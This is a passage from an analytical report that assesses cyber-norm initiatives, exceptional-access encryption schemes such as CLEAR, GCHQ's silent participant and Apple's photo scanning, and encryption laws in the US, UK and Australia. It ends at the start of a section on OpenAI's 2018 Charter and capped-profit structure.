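Lété defended the Call as a place to develop ideas and feed them into UN talks, even without a formal role there. There is some evidence for this. The UN's Open-Ended Working Group took up the protection of the internet's core, although the Call's working group complained that the UN group had folded the idea into "critical infrastructure", a term that states define differently. However, an independent commission had proposed the idea before the Call existed.

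The Paris Call's work on cyber mercenaries is a better example of its influence. In 2023 its supporters recommended rules for governments that buy hacking tools, and two years later the Pall Mall code contained such rules. But the Call was probably one influence among several, because Britain and France had announced their own process before the recommendations came out.

Lété also pointed out that compliance was voluntary and unmonitored, and that the Call had no tool to show whether the principles affected anyone's behaviour. He suggested a liaison hub that might later monitor signatories. The secretariat has coordinated projects but has not monitored them.

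Several signatories' conduct shows why monitoring would have mattered. The World Economic Forum (2018) listed the EU's member states and Mexico among the first supporters. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, names Poland, Hungary and Greece as countries with significant spyware abuses, and Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* adds Mexico and Spain. In 2019 someone used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to repeatedly hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the Polish opposition's election campaign. The leader of Poland's ruling party later admitted that the state had bought Pegasus but denied using it against the opposition.

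Using such a tool on a campaign manager is hard to reconcile with a promise to curb malicious tools, or with the Call's statement that people have the same rights online as offline. The principle on elections covers only foreign interference, so this use does not breach it. The United States is a less clear case. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's 2026 report says that American forces used cyber operations when they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but that the precise role of those operations is unknown.

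The Tech Accord's yearly "thermometer" of cyber conflict shows how loosely the industry measures conduct. The companies judged that the situation had got worse between 2025 and 2026, but the reading fell to 95 degrees because they had changed the scale.

The Pall Mall code also has no way to hold states to account. The Tech Accord cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that any signatory had changed how it handles hacking tools. The study also found that spyware companies still had a presence or infrastructure in seven of the signatories. That presence alone does not break the code, which accepts that governments may use these tools responsibly. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights, objects to that acceptance and told Panagiotopoulos that the process moves from denying the use of spyware to embracing it.

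### The four questions

| Question | Digital Geneva Convention | Paris Call | Pall Mall code for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it form? | Not met | Met, in 2018 | Met, in 2025 |
| Did it get the powers asked for? | Not met | Met, though it asked for none | Met, though it asked for none |
| Did the necessary members join? | Not met | Partly met: the United States joined in 2021; Russia, China and India did not | Partly met: the United States takes part; Israel and India, where many vendors are based, do not |
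| Did conduct change? | Not met | Not met | Not met so far |

The Pall Mall Process has the best chance of improving its last score, because its sponsors buy the hacking tools it covers and license their export. On 11 November 2026 fourteen governments adopted guidelines for the industry. Under the guidelines, vendors should vet their customers and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk (Martin 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The guidelines carry no penalties, and human rights groups think they fall short (Starks 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). But governments can punish a vendor without a treaty, as the United States did when it put NSO Group on a trade blacklist in 2021, more than two years before the Pall Mall Process began.

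## Technical schemes for police access to encrypted data

Police forces buy hacking tools partly because encryption keeps them out of suspects' phones and messages. Many officials would prefer exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities with legal permission to read encrypted data. James Comey, the FBI director, called it a "front door" and wanted companies to build it into their products, but he left the design to them. Between 2016 and 2021, a software executive, two British intelligence officials and Apple each proposed a design.

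### How encryption shuts the company out

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) explains that a phone encrypts its data with a random key, then locks that key with a second one derived from the passcode and often from an identifier unique to the device. On the iPhone, a tamper-resistant chip also limited passcode guesses to one every 80 milliseconds. Apple has neither the passcode nor the key, so it cannot open the phone even under a court order.

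In end-to-end encrypted messaging, each device generates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to that device, but only the private key, which never leaves the device, can decrypt it. The messaging company distributes the public keys, and users have to trust it to send the right ones. If it gave the sender an impostor's key, the impostor could read the message. *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019) describes the usual safeguard, a number that Signal and WhatsApp derive from both users' keys. Two people can compare their numbers by phone, and if the numbers change, they know that a key has changed.

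Exceptional access would add a way around these protections. Ray Ozzie's CLEAR scheme would have added a key to the phone, and the British officials' plan would have added a recipient to the chat. Apple planned to check photos on the phone before uploading them.

### The Clipper chip and the warnings of 2015

The US government had tried exceptional access before. According to a Wired article that Columbia Engineering reprints, a National Security Agency official named Clinton Brooks had the idea in the late 1980s that the government could hold a key to every encryption device and use it only with a warrant. Engineers call this key escrow. In April 1993, after AT&T had developed an affordable device that scrambled phone calls, President Clinton announced the Clipper chip, which used key escrow. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at Bell Labs, then found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating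 the escrow, and the government eventually gave up.

Blaze was one of the fifteen people who wrote *Keys Under Doormats* when Comey revived the idea. Abelson and colleagues had no design to examine, so they worked out what any design would have to do and predicted four kinds of trouble:

- **Old messages.** Modern services delete each key soon after using it, so a thief who steals one cannot read past conversations. This is forward secrecy. Escrow needs a long-lived key that opens everything.
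- **Complexity.** Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test access features, and some would make mistakes that attackers could use.
- **Targets.** Spies and criminals would go after whoever held the keys. Police want quick answers, so the holder could not protect the keys in the usual ways, by storing them offline or splitting them among several people.
- **Other countries.** If American or British police had access, China and others would demand it too.

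The best evidence against these schemes came from telephone networks, where governments already required wiretapping features. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used such a feature in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to 100 senior officials, including the prime minister. The National Security Agency tested telephone switches with these features and found security problems in every one. None of these systems held keys to encrypted data, so the comparison is imperfect, but the later Salt Typhoon intrusions into American phone companies have made it look stronger.

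Abelson and colleagues asked officials for a concrete proposal that outsiders could examine. The first prominent proposal came from Ozzie, who created the office software Lotus Notes and served as Microsoft's chief technical officer.

### Ray Ozzie's CLEAR

Ozzie thought of the scheme in about two weeks and began showing it to small groups in September 2016. Wired made it public in April 2018. It worked like this:

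1. The phone's maker, for example Apple, generates a pair of keys. It puts the public key in every phone and keeps the private key in a tamper-resistant machine in a guarded vault.
2. When someone first activates a phone, the phone creates a secret PIN that can unlock it. The phone encrypts the PIN with the maker's public key and stores the result.
3. Police who have seized the phone and obtained a warrant make it display the encrypted PIN as a code on the screen, and send that to the maker.
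4. Trusted employees enter the vault, decrypt the PIN with the private key and send it back.
5. The police unlock the phone. A chip inside then destroys itself, which freezes the contents as evidence and leaves the phone permanently unusable.

Police could not use CLEAR remotely, and each PIN would open only one phone. The owner would also notice, since the phone would never work again after police opened it.

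In January 2018 Ozzie presented CLEAR to about fifteen people at Columbia University. One of them, the cryptographer Eran Tromer, found a flaw during the meeting. *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol* (Tromer 2018) later described how a criminal could exploit it. The criminal steals a phone, makes it display its encrypted PIN, and programs a second phone to display the same code. The criminal then leaves the second phone where police will seize it, perhaps at a staged crime scene. The police get a warrant, obtain the PIN from the phone's maker and enter it into the planted phone, which transmits it to the criminal, who uses it to unlock the stolen phone.

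The attack works because the maker can check the warrant but not whether the code belongs to the phone the officers have. Tromer acknowledged that a criminal would have to repeat the attack for every victim, so nobody could open phones in bulk this way. He thought that stronger authentication, combined with tamper-resistant hardware or precise timing of the phone's responses, might prevent the attack but would add cost and fragility.

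Ozzie accepted that the flaw was real and said he could fix it. Steven Bellovin, a Columbia computer scientist who was present, was more troubled by how long it had gone unnoticed. In *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018), he recalled hearing Ozzie present the scheme the previous May to an audience that included several well-known cryptographers, none of whom had seen the problem.

In *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal* (2018), Bellovin, Blaze, Ronald Rivest and two other researchers raised wider objections. The phone's maker would have to tell real police requests from false ones, and the United States alone has about 15,000 police agencies. It would also have to use the private key several times a day without ever losing control of it. Ozzie answered that companies already guard equally important keys, the ones they use to sign software updates, and argued that if Apple can protect those, it can protect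 one more.

Critics replied that companies use signing keys rarely, and that a key is harder to protect the more often people handle it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, added that misuse of a signing key tends to be discovered because the thief has to send out a fake update that someone may notice, whereas a thief with a decryption key can use it secretly for years. Ozzie pointed out that Apple already manages keys for thousands of app developers, which shows that a company can handle the volume but does not address the risk of undetected misuse. The self-destructing chip reduces that risk only partly, since someone who has stolen a phone for its data will not mind that the phone stops working.

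Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer at Stanford, noted in *Ray Ozzie's Key-Escrow Proposal Does Not Solve the Encryption Debate* that, because of that chip, police would ruin the phones of victims and witnesses as well as suspects. Police could also press people to unlock their phones by warning that a search under a warrant would ruin the devices. The FBI said at the time that it could not open almost 7,800 devices a year, but it soon admitted that it had overcounted.

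Ozzie's best argument for CLEAR was that without exceptional access, police buy tools that exploit security holes in phones, and criminals can use the same holes. In 2018, the American company Grayshift sold a tool that opened 300 phones for $15,000. CLEAR at least required a warrant and a vendor's consent. Bellovin and colleagues argued instead that because police could already get into phones with such tools, they did not need to weaken everyone's phone. Ozzie presented his scheme to Apple, Google and Facebook, but none was interested.

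### The National Academies' framework

Early in 2018 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a framework for judging such schemes. It has eight questions and no pass mark, and the committee did not assess any scheme itself. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018) applied the first seven questions to CLEAR in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies’ Framework*. They left out the eighth, which asks whether a scheme would be subject to effective evaluation and oversight over time. Two of the five researchers, Dan Boneh and Susan Landau, had served on the committee.

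| The framework asks about | Their answer for CLEAR |
|---|---|
| Access at the scale, speed and reliability that police want | Phones only, not messages; an owner could defeat it with an extra encryption app |
| Security of the data and of computers generally | Too little detail to assess fully; anyone who stole a maker's key could attack all its phones |
| Privacy, civil liberties and human rights | Too little detail; oppressive governments could abuse it |
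| Commerce and innovation | A burden on small firms and open-source developers, who would have to staff an unlocking service |
| Cost, and who pays | Police would probably replace each ruined phone; makers would pay to build the system and could bill police for using it |
| Consistency with law and other government aims | Foreign governments could open the phones of travelling Americans |
| The international context | Other countries would demand the same access, and many would want unlocking centres on their own soil |

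They called CLEAR "a sketch of an idea, not a fully fledged proposal". That was a fair description. Ozzie himself told critics that his scheme "isn't The Answer, nor is there one", and said he only wanted to refute the claim that exceptional access was impossible. But a legislature can't mandate an unfinished scheme, and most of the framework's questions concern the parts Ozzie had left out.

### A silent participant in the chat

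CLEAR did not cover messages. In November 2018, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested a method that did. Their paper, *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018), first set out six principles for any scheme. Levy and Robinson rejected a government-held master key as "catastrophically dumb" and wanted an employee of the company to take part in every authorised request. They also said that access should not change the trust between a company and its users, and that transparency was essential.

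Levy and Robinson's example relied on the company's control of public keys. On receiving a warrant, the company would add a police device to the suspect's chat as another member and suppress the usual notice that someone has joined. The participants' apps would then encrypt each new message for the police as well. Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines, and said that "you don't even have to touch the encryption".

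The officials' design avoids some of the problems that Abelson and colleagues had predicted, and in that respect it is better than escrow. It has no master key to steal, and it preserves forward secrecy because the police device receives only messages sent after it joins.

Most of the difficulties come from keeping the extra member secret. In May 2019, forty-seven organisations, companies and experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, published an open letter to GCHQ that supported the six principles but argued that the example broke them. To hide the extra member, a company would have to change the software that every user runs, so a mistake could expose people who were not under investigation. Safety numbers would also lose their purpose, since an app that hides a new key cannot accurately show which keys are in use.

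Landau (2018), in *Exceptional Access*, praised the principles of the officials Levy and Robinson but rejected their telephone comparison, because end-to-end encrypted messaging services promise that nobody can listen and phone companies never did. Levy and Robinson were right that their scheme would leave the mathematics of the encryption unchanged. But users rely on knowing who holds the keys, and the scheme would deceive them about it.

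Levy welcomed the letter and called the proposal hypothetical, according to SecurityWeek. No messaging company has announced that it adopted the method, but a company acting under a secret order would not announce it. The evidence that the method was not adopted is therefore weaker than for CLEAR, which could not work without a visible feature in every phone. Levy and Robinson thought that details of any such system might well become public, because researchers study these apps so closely.

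### Apple's photo scanning

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find images of child sexual abuse among photos stored on its iCloud service. It would have used client-side scanning, in which software checks content on the user's own device. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) compares this to reading a letter before the writer seals the envelope.

Apple would have put a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images on every iPhone, scrambled so that users could not read it. Before uploading a photo, the phone would have computed the photo's fingerprint with a program called NeuralHash, which was meant to recognise an image even if it had been resized. The phone would have compared the fingerprint with the list and attached the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could have read the results only after about 30 matches from one account. Its staff would then have checked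 the images and reported real cases to a US child protection centre.

This scheme offered narrower access than CLEAR or the silent participant. Police could not have used it to read a chosen suspect's photos, and Apple would have learned nothing about people whose pictures did not match. The arguments for it were also strong. British officials warned that end-to-end encryption on Facebook's services would end 12 million reports of suspected abuse a year (Squires 2019, *Written testimony of Chloe Squires, Director National Security, Home Office*). Scanning on the phone could keep such reports coming even if the company could no longer read what it stored.

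Critics mainly objected that a government could press Apple to add political images to the list, and users would never know because the phone has no way to identify what a fingerprint represents. Apple said it would refuse. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple answered that the final version would differ and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

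### Client-side scanning in 2026

Software that examines images on the phone is in ordinary use. Apple's Communication Safety, discussed in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025), warns children about nude pictures. It does not report anyone to Apple or the police, so it is not exceptional access.

The European Union came closest to requiring more. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a regulation against child sexual abuse, which opponents call Chat Control, covered encrypted messages. By late 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded them, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A temporary regulation, valid until April 2028, lets companies scan messages voluntarily, except those with end-to-end encryption. The Chinese edition, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), infers that client-side scanning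 should also fall outside the permanent rules.

The exclusion could still change. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that important points were unsettled in talks due to end on 8 December. The exclusion is also more a political bargain than a judgment about the technology, since France's representative described it as a concession by governments to the European Parliament.

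### Scoring the two sides

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An FBI unit, 1992: within three years, police would understand at most 40% of wiretaps | Police surveillance grew more effective | Failed |
| Abelson and colleagues, 2015: tying an unlocking key to the right phone would not be easy | Tromer defeated CLEAR at exactly that point | Held |
| Abelson and colleagues: exceptional access would let criminals and hostile states in | No major phone or messaging company is known to have built it | Untested |
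| Levy and Robinson, 2018: their principles "will enable solutions" that do not undermine privacy or security | No such solution is public | Unfulfilled after eight years |
| Squires, 2019: balanced solutions "will be possible in the majority of cases" | No case is public | Unfulfilled after seven years |

The forecast about unlocking keys is the most impressive. Abelson and colleagues had dishonest police in mind when they asked how a maker could stop agencies from requesting keys to phones they did not lawfully hold. Tromer later showed that honest police could be tricked into requesting such keys. *More on the Going Dark Debate* (Schneier 2016) lists warning signs that some of the group published that year. CLEAR had two of them, reliance on a single powerful key and repeated use of valuable keys by people who deny that this adds risk.

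Nobody has produced a safe design for exceptional access since 2015, as the cryptographers predicted, but their record is less decisive than it looks. It is easier to be right in predicting that something will not happen, and the cryptographers helped make their prediction come true, because companies that did not want to build exceptional access could cite them. The stronger claim, that no safe design can exist, remains unproven. Bellovin and colleagues stopped short of it, writing that a safe version of CLEAR was possible but "not plausible".

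The officials' forecasts are unfulfilled partly because no one could try the silent participant at scale without a messaging company's cooperation. But the officials accepted in 2018 that any solution needed outside review, and the experts best placed to review the only example they published opposed it.

### The four questions

For a technical scheme, forming means that a company puts it into a product.

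| Question | CLEAR | Silent participant | Apple's photo scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it form? | Not met | Not met, as far as outsiders can tell | Not met: Apple dropped it |
| Did it get the powers asked for? | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Did the necessary members join? | Not met: Apple, Google and Facebook were not interested | Not met: Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp signed the letter against it | Not met: the only company it needed withdrew |
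| Did conduct change? | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Companies instead extended end-to-end encryption. On the day Apple confirmed that it had abandoned photo scanning, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos and backups, which Britain later targeted in a secret order to the company. A year later Facebook began making end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger, which British officials had tried to prevent.

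## Laws on access to encrypted data

The technical schemes failed partly because they depended on companies agreeing to build them. A law could force companies to help, and politicians in three countries tried to pass such laws between 2016 and 2018.

| Measure | What it could compel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Digital security commission (US, February 2016) | Nothing; 16 experts would have advised Congress | Congress never passed it |
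| Draft bill by Senators Burr and Feinstein (US, April 2016) | Readable data, or help in getting it, under a court order | The senators never introduced it |
| Investigatory Powers Act (UK, November 2016) | A lasting ability to help with surveillance, which can include removing encryption | Became law |
| Assistance and Access Act (Australia, December 2018) | Help a company can already give, or a new ability to help | Became law |

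### What each measure asked for

The American proposals grew out of a dispute over an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the phone's passcode. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case in March after someone else opened the phone.

Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, published their draft the next month. It covered makers of devices and software as well as messaging companies. In serious cases, a company that received a court order would have had to supply data in readable form or give the technical help needed to make it readable. The draft barred officials from requiring or forbidding any particular design, but a company that used end-to-end encryption could not have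 obeyed an order without changing its design. Senator Ron Wyden promised to block the bill, and the White House did not back it.

Senator Mark Warner and Representative Michael McCaul had proposed the commission to avoid that fight. Its members would have included police, intelligence officials, cryptographers, and people from technology companies and civil liberties groups. A bipartisan group of House members studied the subject anyway and concluded that December that "any measure that weakens encryption works against the national interest".

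Under the British Act, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. The notice can require the company to remove encryption it applied itself, where this is reasonably practicable. Investigators still need a warrant to see anyone's data. A senior judge must approve each notice. The company can ask for a review but cannot reveal that the notice exists without permission.

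The Department of Home Affairs' *Annual Report 2024–25* (2026) describes the graduated powers in Australia's law. Agencies can use a technical assistance request to ask a company for voluntary help, or a technical assistance notice to compel help that the company is already able to give. A technical capability notice, which two ministers must approve, can compel a company to build something new. Companies that refuse to obey a notice face fines, according to CSIS's *Revisiting Australia's Encryption Landscape*.

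Schneier on Security's *Australia Threatens to Force Companies to Break Encryption* argues that the third power lets the government force companies to build backdoors. The Act forbids agencies from asking for a "systemic weakness" or a new ability to decrypt data. But it defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology, and exempts weaknesses introduced selectively for one person's devices. The silent participant proposal shows how hard it is to separate the two, since accessing one suspect's chat would have meant changing everyone's app. No Australian court has yet settled such a case.

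### How dark investigations went

FBI director James Comey used the phrase "going dark" in a speech in October 2014 to describe a future in which police had the legal right to see evidence but lacked the technical means. The FBI often cited its count of locked phones. Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, said that agents had failed to open 7,775 devices in the year to September 2017, more than half of those they had tried.

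In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that the FBI had counted many locked devices more than once because it had added up three overlapping databases. The correct figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, and one internal estimate put it at about 1,200. That still left a lot of evidence out of reach, but the FBI had overstated the problem about sixfold while asking Congress for new powers.

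The "going dark" forecast is too broad to judge as simply right or wrong. Police did lose access to the contents of many messages. WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for about a billion people in April 2016. In April 2024 Mike Burgess, head of the Australian intelligence agency ASIO, said his officers could not read encrypted messages they had intercepted unless technology companies helped, AAP reported.

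The stronger claim, that investigations would fail for lack of evidence, has proved less accurate. In 2020 French and Dutch police read millions of messages on EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. The FBI secretly ran a similar network, ANOM, which led to more than 800 arrests in 2021.

*Don't Panic*, published in February 2016 by Harvard's Berkman Center, had predicted something like this mixture. Its signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Matthew Olsen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center. They expected three things:

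- Most companies would not adopt end-to-end encryption widely, because they earn money from users' data and customers want to recover lost accounts.
- Data about communications, such as who contacted whom and when, would mostly stay unencrypted because networks need it to work.
- Cameras, cars and household devices with sensors would give police new sources of evidence.

The prediction about companies failed for messaging within two months, when WhatsApp completed its change, but held better for email. The other two predictions have held. In the year to June 2025, the Australian agencies covered by the Department of Home Affairs report authorised access to existing communications records 364,868 times. They also obtained 2,726 interception warrants, which let them listen to or read the communications themselves. Interception still contributed to 2,156 arrests and 1,004 convictions.

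Those totals don't include investigations that police abandoned because they could not read encrypted data. Interception warrants also fell by 281 in a year, which could reflect encryption or an ordinary change in caseload. Location records may give a murder investigator enough to arrest a suspect, but records of contacts don't reveal what a terrorist cell is planning. Burgess's complaint and the optimism of *Don't Panic* can therefore both be justified.

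### The attack on American wiretap systems

Critics had warned that spies and criminals would attack any system built for police access. A 1994 US law requires phone companies to build their networks so that police can tap calls. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had entered the networks of several American phone companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and might have reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

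The FBI and the US cyber security agency, CISA, confirmed in November that hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information about court-ordered surveillance, which can reveal to a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI is watching.

In December 2024 officials from CISA and the FBI advised Americans to use encrypted calls and messages. CISA then published guidance telling senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. The FBI's narrower advice was to use "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that a company can unlock when a court orders it.

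The critics' forecast was partly right. Hackers reached material that existed because of police access, but they seem to have entered mainly through badly protected network equipment. The wiretap systems also held no master keys to encrypted messages. An attack on a store of such keys could do far more damage, but that part of the warning remains untested.

### How often Australia has used its powers

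Australian police used the new powers 11 times in 2019–20, the first full year the powers were in force (iTnews, *Law enforcement used encryption-busting laws 11 times last year*). New South Wales Police issued the first compulsory notice the following year, to an unnamed company during a murder investigation (iTnews, *NSW Police issues first coercive notice under encryption-busting powers*). The federal police issued their first two compulsory notices in 2023–24 (InnovationAus, *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*).

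In 2024–25, police forces and the national criminal intelligence agency made 58 voluntary requests, two fewer than the year before, and issued no compulsory notices. New South Wales Police made 43 of the requests. Of the 58, 23 concerned homicide, 11 concerned drugs and two concerned terrorism. The government had pressed parliament to pass the Act before Christmas 2018 because of the risk of terrorism.

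No police force or agency in these totals has received help through the strongest power, the technical capability notice. The totals leave out ASIO, which can also use all three powers, so a secret notice for intelligence purposes remains possible.

One explanation for the low numbers is that companies help willingly, perhaps because they know police could compel them. A senior Australian official made a similar point to Canadian senators in November 2026, saying that the system depends heavily on cooperation (Bronskill, 2026, *Australian ‘lawful access’ system relies on co-operation, official tells senators*). But in 2024, more than five years after the Act passed, Burgess was still asking companies to do more, which he would not have needed to do if voluntary help had opened end-to-end encrypted messages. He also said he wanted no new laws, and later threatened to use the power to compel.

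Fears of widespread abuse have little support so far either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose staff inspect how agencies use the powers, found no serious or systemic breaches in 2024–25 (Anderson (2025), in *Ombudsman Oversight of Covert Electronic Surveillance*). But some officers had kept poor records of why a request was reasonable and proportionate, which makes it hard to check whether the request should have been made.

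### Apple and the secret notice

In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, the optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud that Apple had announced in December 2022. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice applied to users worldwide. It would have required Apple to provide the stored data under a warrant and remove encryption where reasonably practicable.

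The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February. It also reported that Apple would probably stop offering encrypted storage in Britain to avoid breaking its promises to users elsewhere (Singh and Johnson, 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). Apple did so before the end of the month.

British customers can no longer turn the setting on. Apple listed ten kinds of data that lose the option of end-to-end encryption, including photos, notes and device backups. Another 15, such as saved passwords and health data, remain end-to-end encrypted by default. iMessage and FaceTime do too, but a standard iCloud backup can include a key to the user's stored messages, so the loss of end-to-end encrypted backups gives investigators a possible route to some messages.

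Apple could not turn the setting off for people who already had it, so it said they would have to do so themselves within a period it would announce. By December 2026 it had still not made them do so, according to a comment by the technology writer Alexander Cohen on Schneier (2026), *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*.

The American government objected to the order's reach. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote that forcing Apple to create a backdoor to Americans' data would clearly violate their privacy. President Trump compared the order to something "you hear about with China". On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand as it applied to Americans.

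The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a second order in September, this time only for British users. It is unclear whether that means citizens, residents or anyone inside the country, a question Privacy International raises in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. American pressure seems to have narrowed the order, but it did not restore the setting for British customers.

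Apple had meanwhile gone to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office first wanted to keep the whole hearing secret, including the fact that it was taking place. The tribunal refused, and in April 2025 it named the parties. In October it dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". Apple brought a new claim in July 2026, while Privacy International, the rights group Liberty and two individuals continued their own claims.

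### The judgment of November 2026

The government still refused to confirm or deny that it had given Apple a notice, arguing that doing either would harm national security. It started with a strong advantage, because the tribunal's rules forbid the tribunal from disclosing anything that would cause such harm. The tribunal had also said in its 2025 ruling that it must accept the home secretary's view unless that view is irrational or legally flawed.

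On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the Home Office's argument and confirmed that the notice to Apple exists. The judges wrote, "Anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice. The Home Office said it had investigated and found no source, but gave the tribunal no details. The Home Office had also let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general.

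The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes another weakness in the government's case. The tribunal had named Apple as a claimant in April 2025, and the Home Office produced no assessment showing that this had done any damage in the following 17 months.

The GCHQ officials Levy and Robinson were right to expect that such arrangements would become public. News of the Apple notice got out after about a month.

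A government spokesperson then said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police (Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). That is a fair description for customers on the standard setting, but Apple had no such ability for customers using Advanced Data Protection.

The judgment settled little else. It left three matters open:

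- **Whether the notice is lawful.** Apple has five grounds of challenge. Two of them ask whether the power can reach interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers.
- **How much of its content the public will see.** The judges agreed that publishing everything would damage national security, but they did not accept that every detail had to stay secret.
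- **Whether such notices respect human rights**, which is the subject of the campaigners' claim.

The tribunal first planned to hear the campaigners' case in January 2026, then in December. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), say that the parties now expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. A ruling on whether the government may do this would therefore come at least two years after the first notice.

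### Whether other countries followed

Critics expected that if one democracy passed an access law, other democracies would follow and authoritarian governments would demand the same access. The best evidence that other democracies followed is Australia, which adopted the term "technical capability notice" two years after Britain did. Canada's government proposed similar powers in June 2025, with an exception for "systemic" vulnerabilities. But in March 2025 French deputies rejected a clause that would have made messaging companies let police into encrypted chats. There is little evidence that authoritarian governments acted because of the British or Australian laws, since many had demanded access to data long before.

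The European Union has not adopted a duty to open encrypted messages, and its negotiators have so far kept such messages out of the planned scanning rules. In June 2025 the European Commission published a plan for police access to data. It promised to study technical ways to reach encrypted data, improve decryption tools for the EU police agency Europol, and reconsider requiring companies to keep communications records. The plan covers research and possible legislation, and gives police no new power to compel companies. The forecast that other states would copy the laws has partly held.

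Critics also predicted that companies would withdraw features rather than weaken them. Apple withdrew one in Britain. No major company is known to have done so in Australia, where police have never used the power most likely to prompt a withdrawal.

### The four questions

A law counts as formed when it takes effect, and its necessary members are the companies that have to comply. The American commission was never formed and fails all four tests.

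| Question | Burr and Feinstein's draft | UK Investigatory Powers Act | Australia's Assistance and Access Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it form? | Not met | Met, in 2016 | Met, in 2018 |
| Did it get the powers asked for? | Not met | Met, though their reach is before the tribunal | Met, with a ban on systemic weaknesses that the government itself had proposed |
| Did the necessary members join? | Not met | Partly met: Apple withdrew the feature and went to court; any other notices are secret | Partly met: companies answer police requests, but ASIO wanted more |
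| Did conduct change? | Not met | Partly met: Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users | Not met for end-to-end encryption, as far as outsiders can tell |

The British Act is the only one of these measures known to have changed a product. Apple did not build the access the government asked for, but investigators with a warrant can now obtain data that new British customers might otherwise have encrypted so that Apple could not read it. People in Britain who are not suspected of anything lose the setting too. If the tribunal rules against the notice in 2027, Apple could offer the setting again, and the government would lose most of what it gained.

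## OpenAI's Charter and its nonprofit control

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 with donations, so that it could develop AI without having to make a profit. In April 2018, when it was a small nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, it tried to set limits on itself with a Charter. The Charter set out how OpenAI would behave as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

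### The four commitments

- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI would use any influence it had over AGI for everyone's benefit, and would avoid uses that concentrate power unduly. It expected to need a lot of money and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers.
- **Long-term safety.** OpenAI would do safety research and encourage other laboratories to use it. It feared a race that left no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be that the rival was more likely than not to succeed within two years.
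- **Technical leadership.** OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would not be enough.
- **Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI would work with other institutions. It was publishing most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this, while sharing work on safety, policy and standards became more important.

Nearly all of these statements are pledges. The sentence about publishing is an unusual forecast, because OpenAI was predicting its own conduct. The promise to stop competing is conditional, as was Baruch's promise to give up the bomb. OpenAI's promise is consistent with the rest of the Charter, where OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else reach beneficial AGI.

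### Capped profits and the Microsoft clause

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, under the control of the nonprofit's board. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times the original stake for the first investors, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an essay on the later restructuring, the company's operating agreement put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

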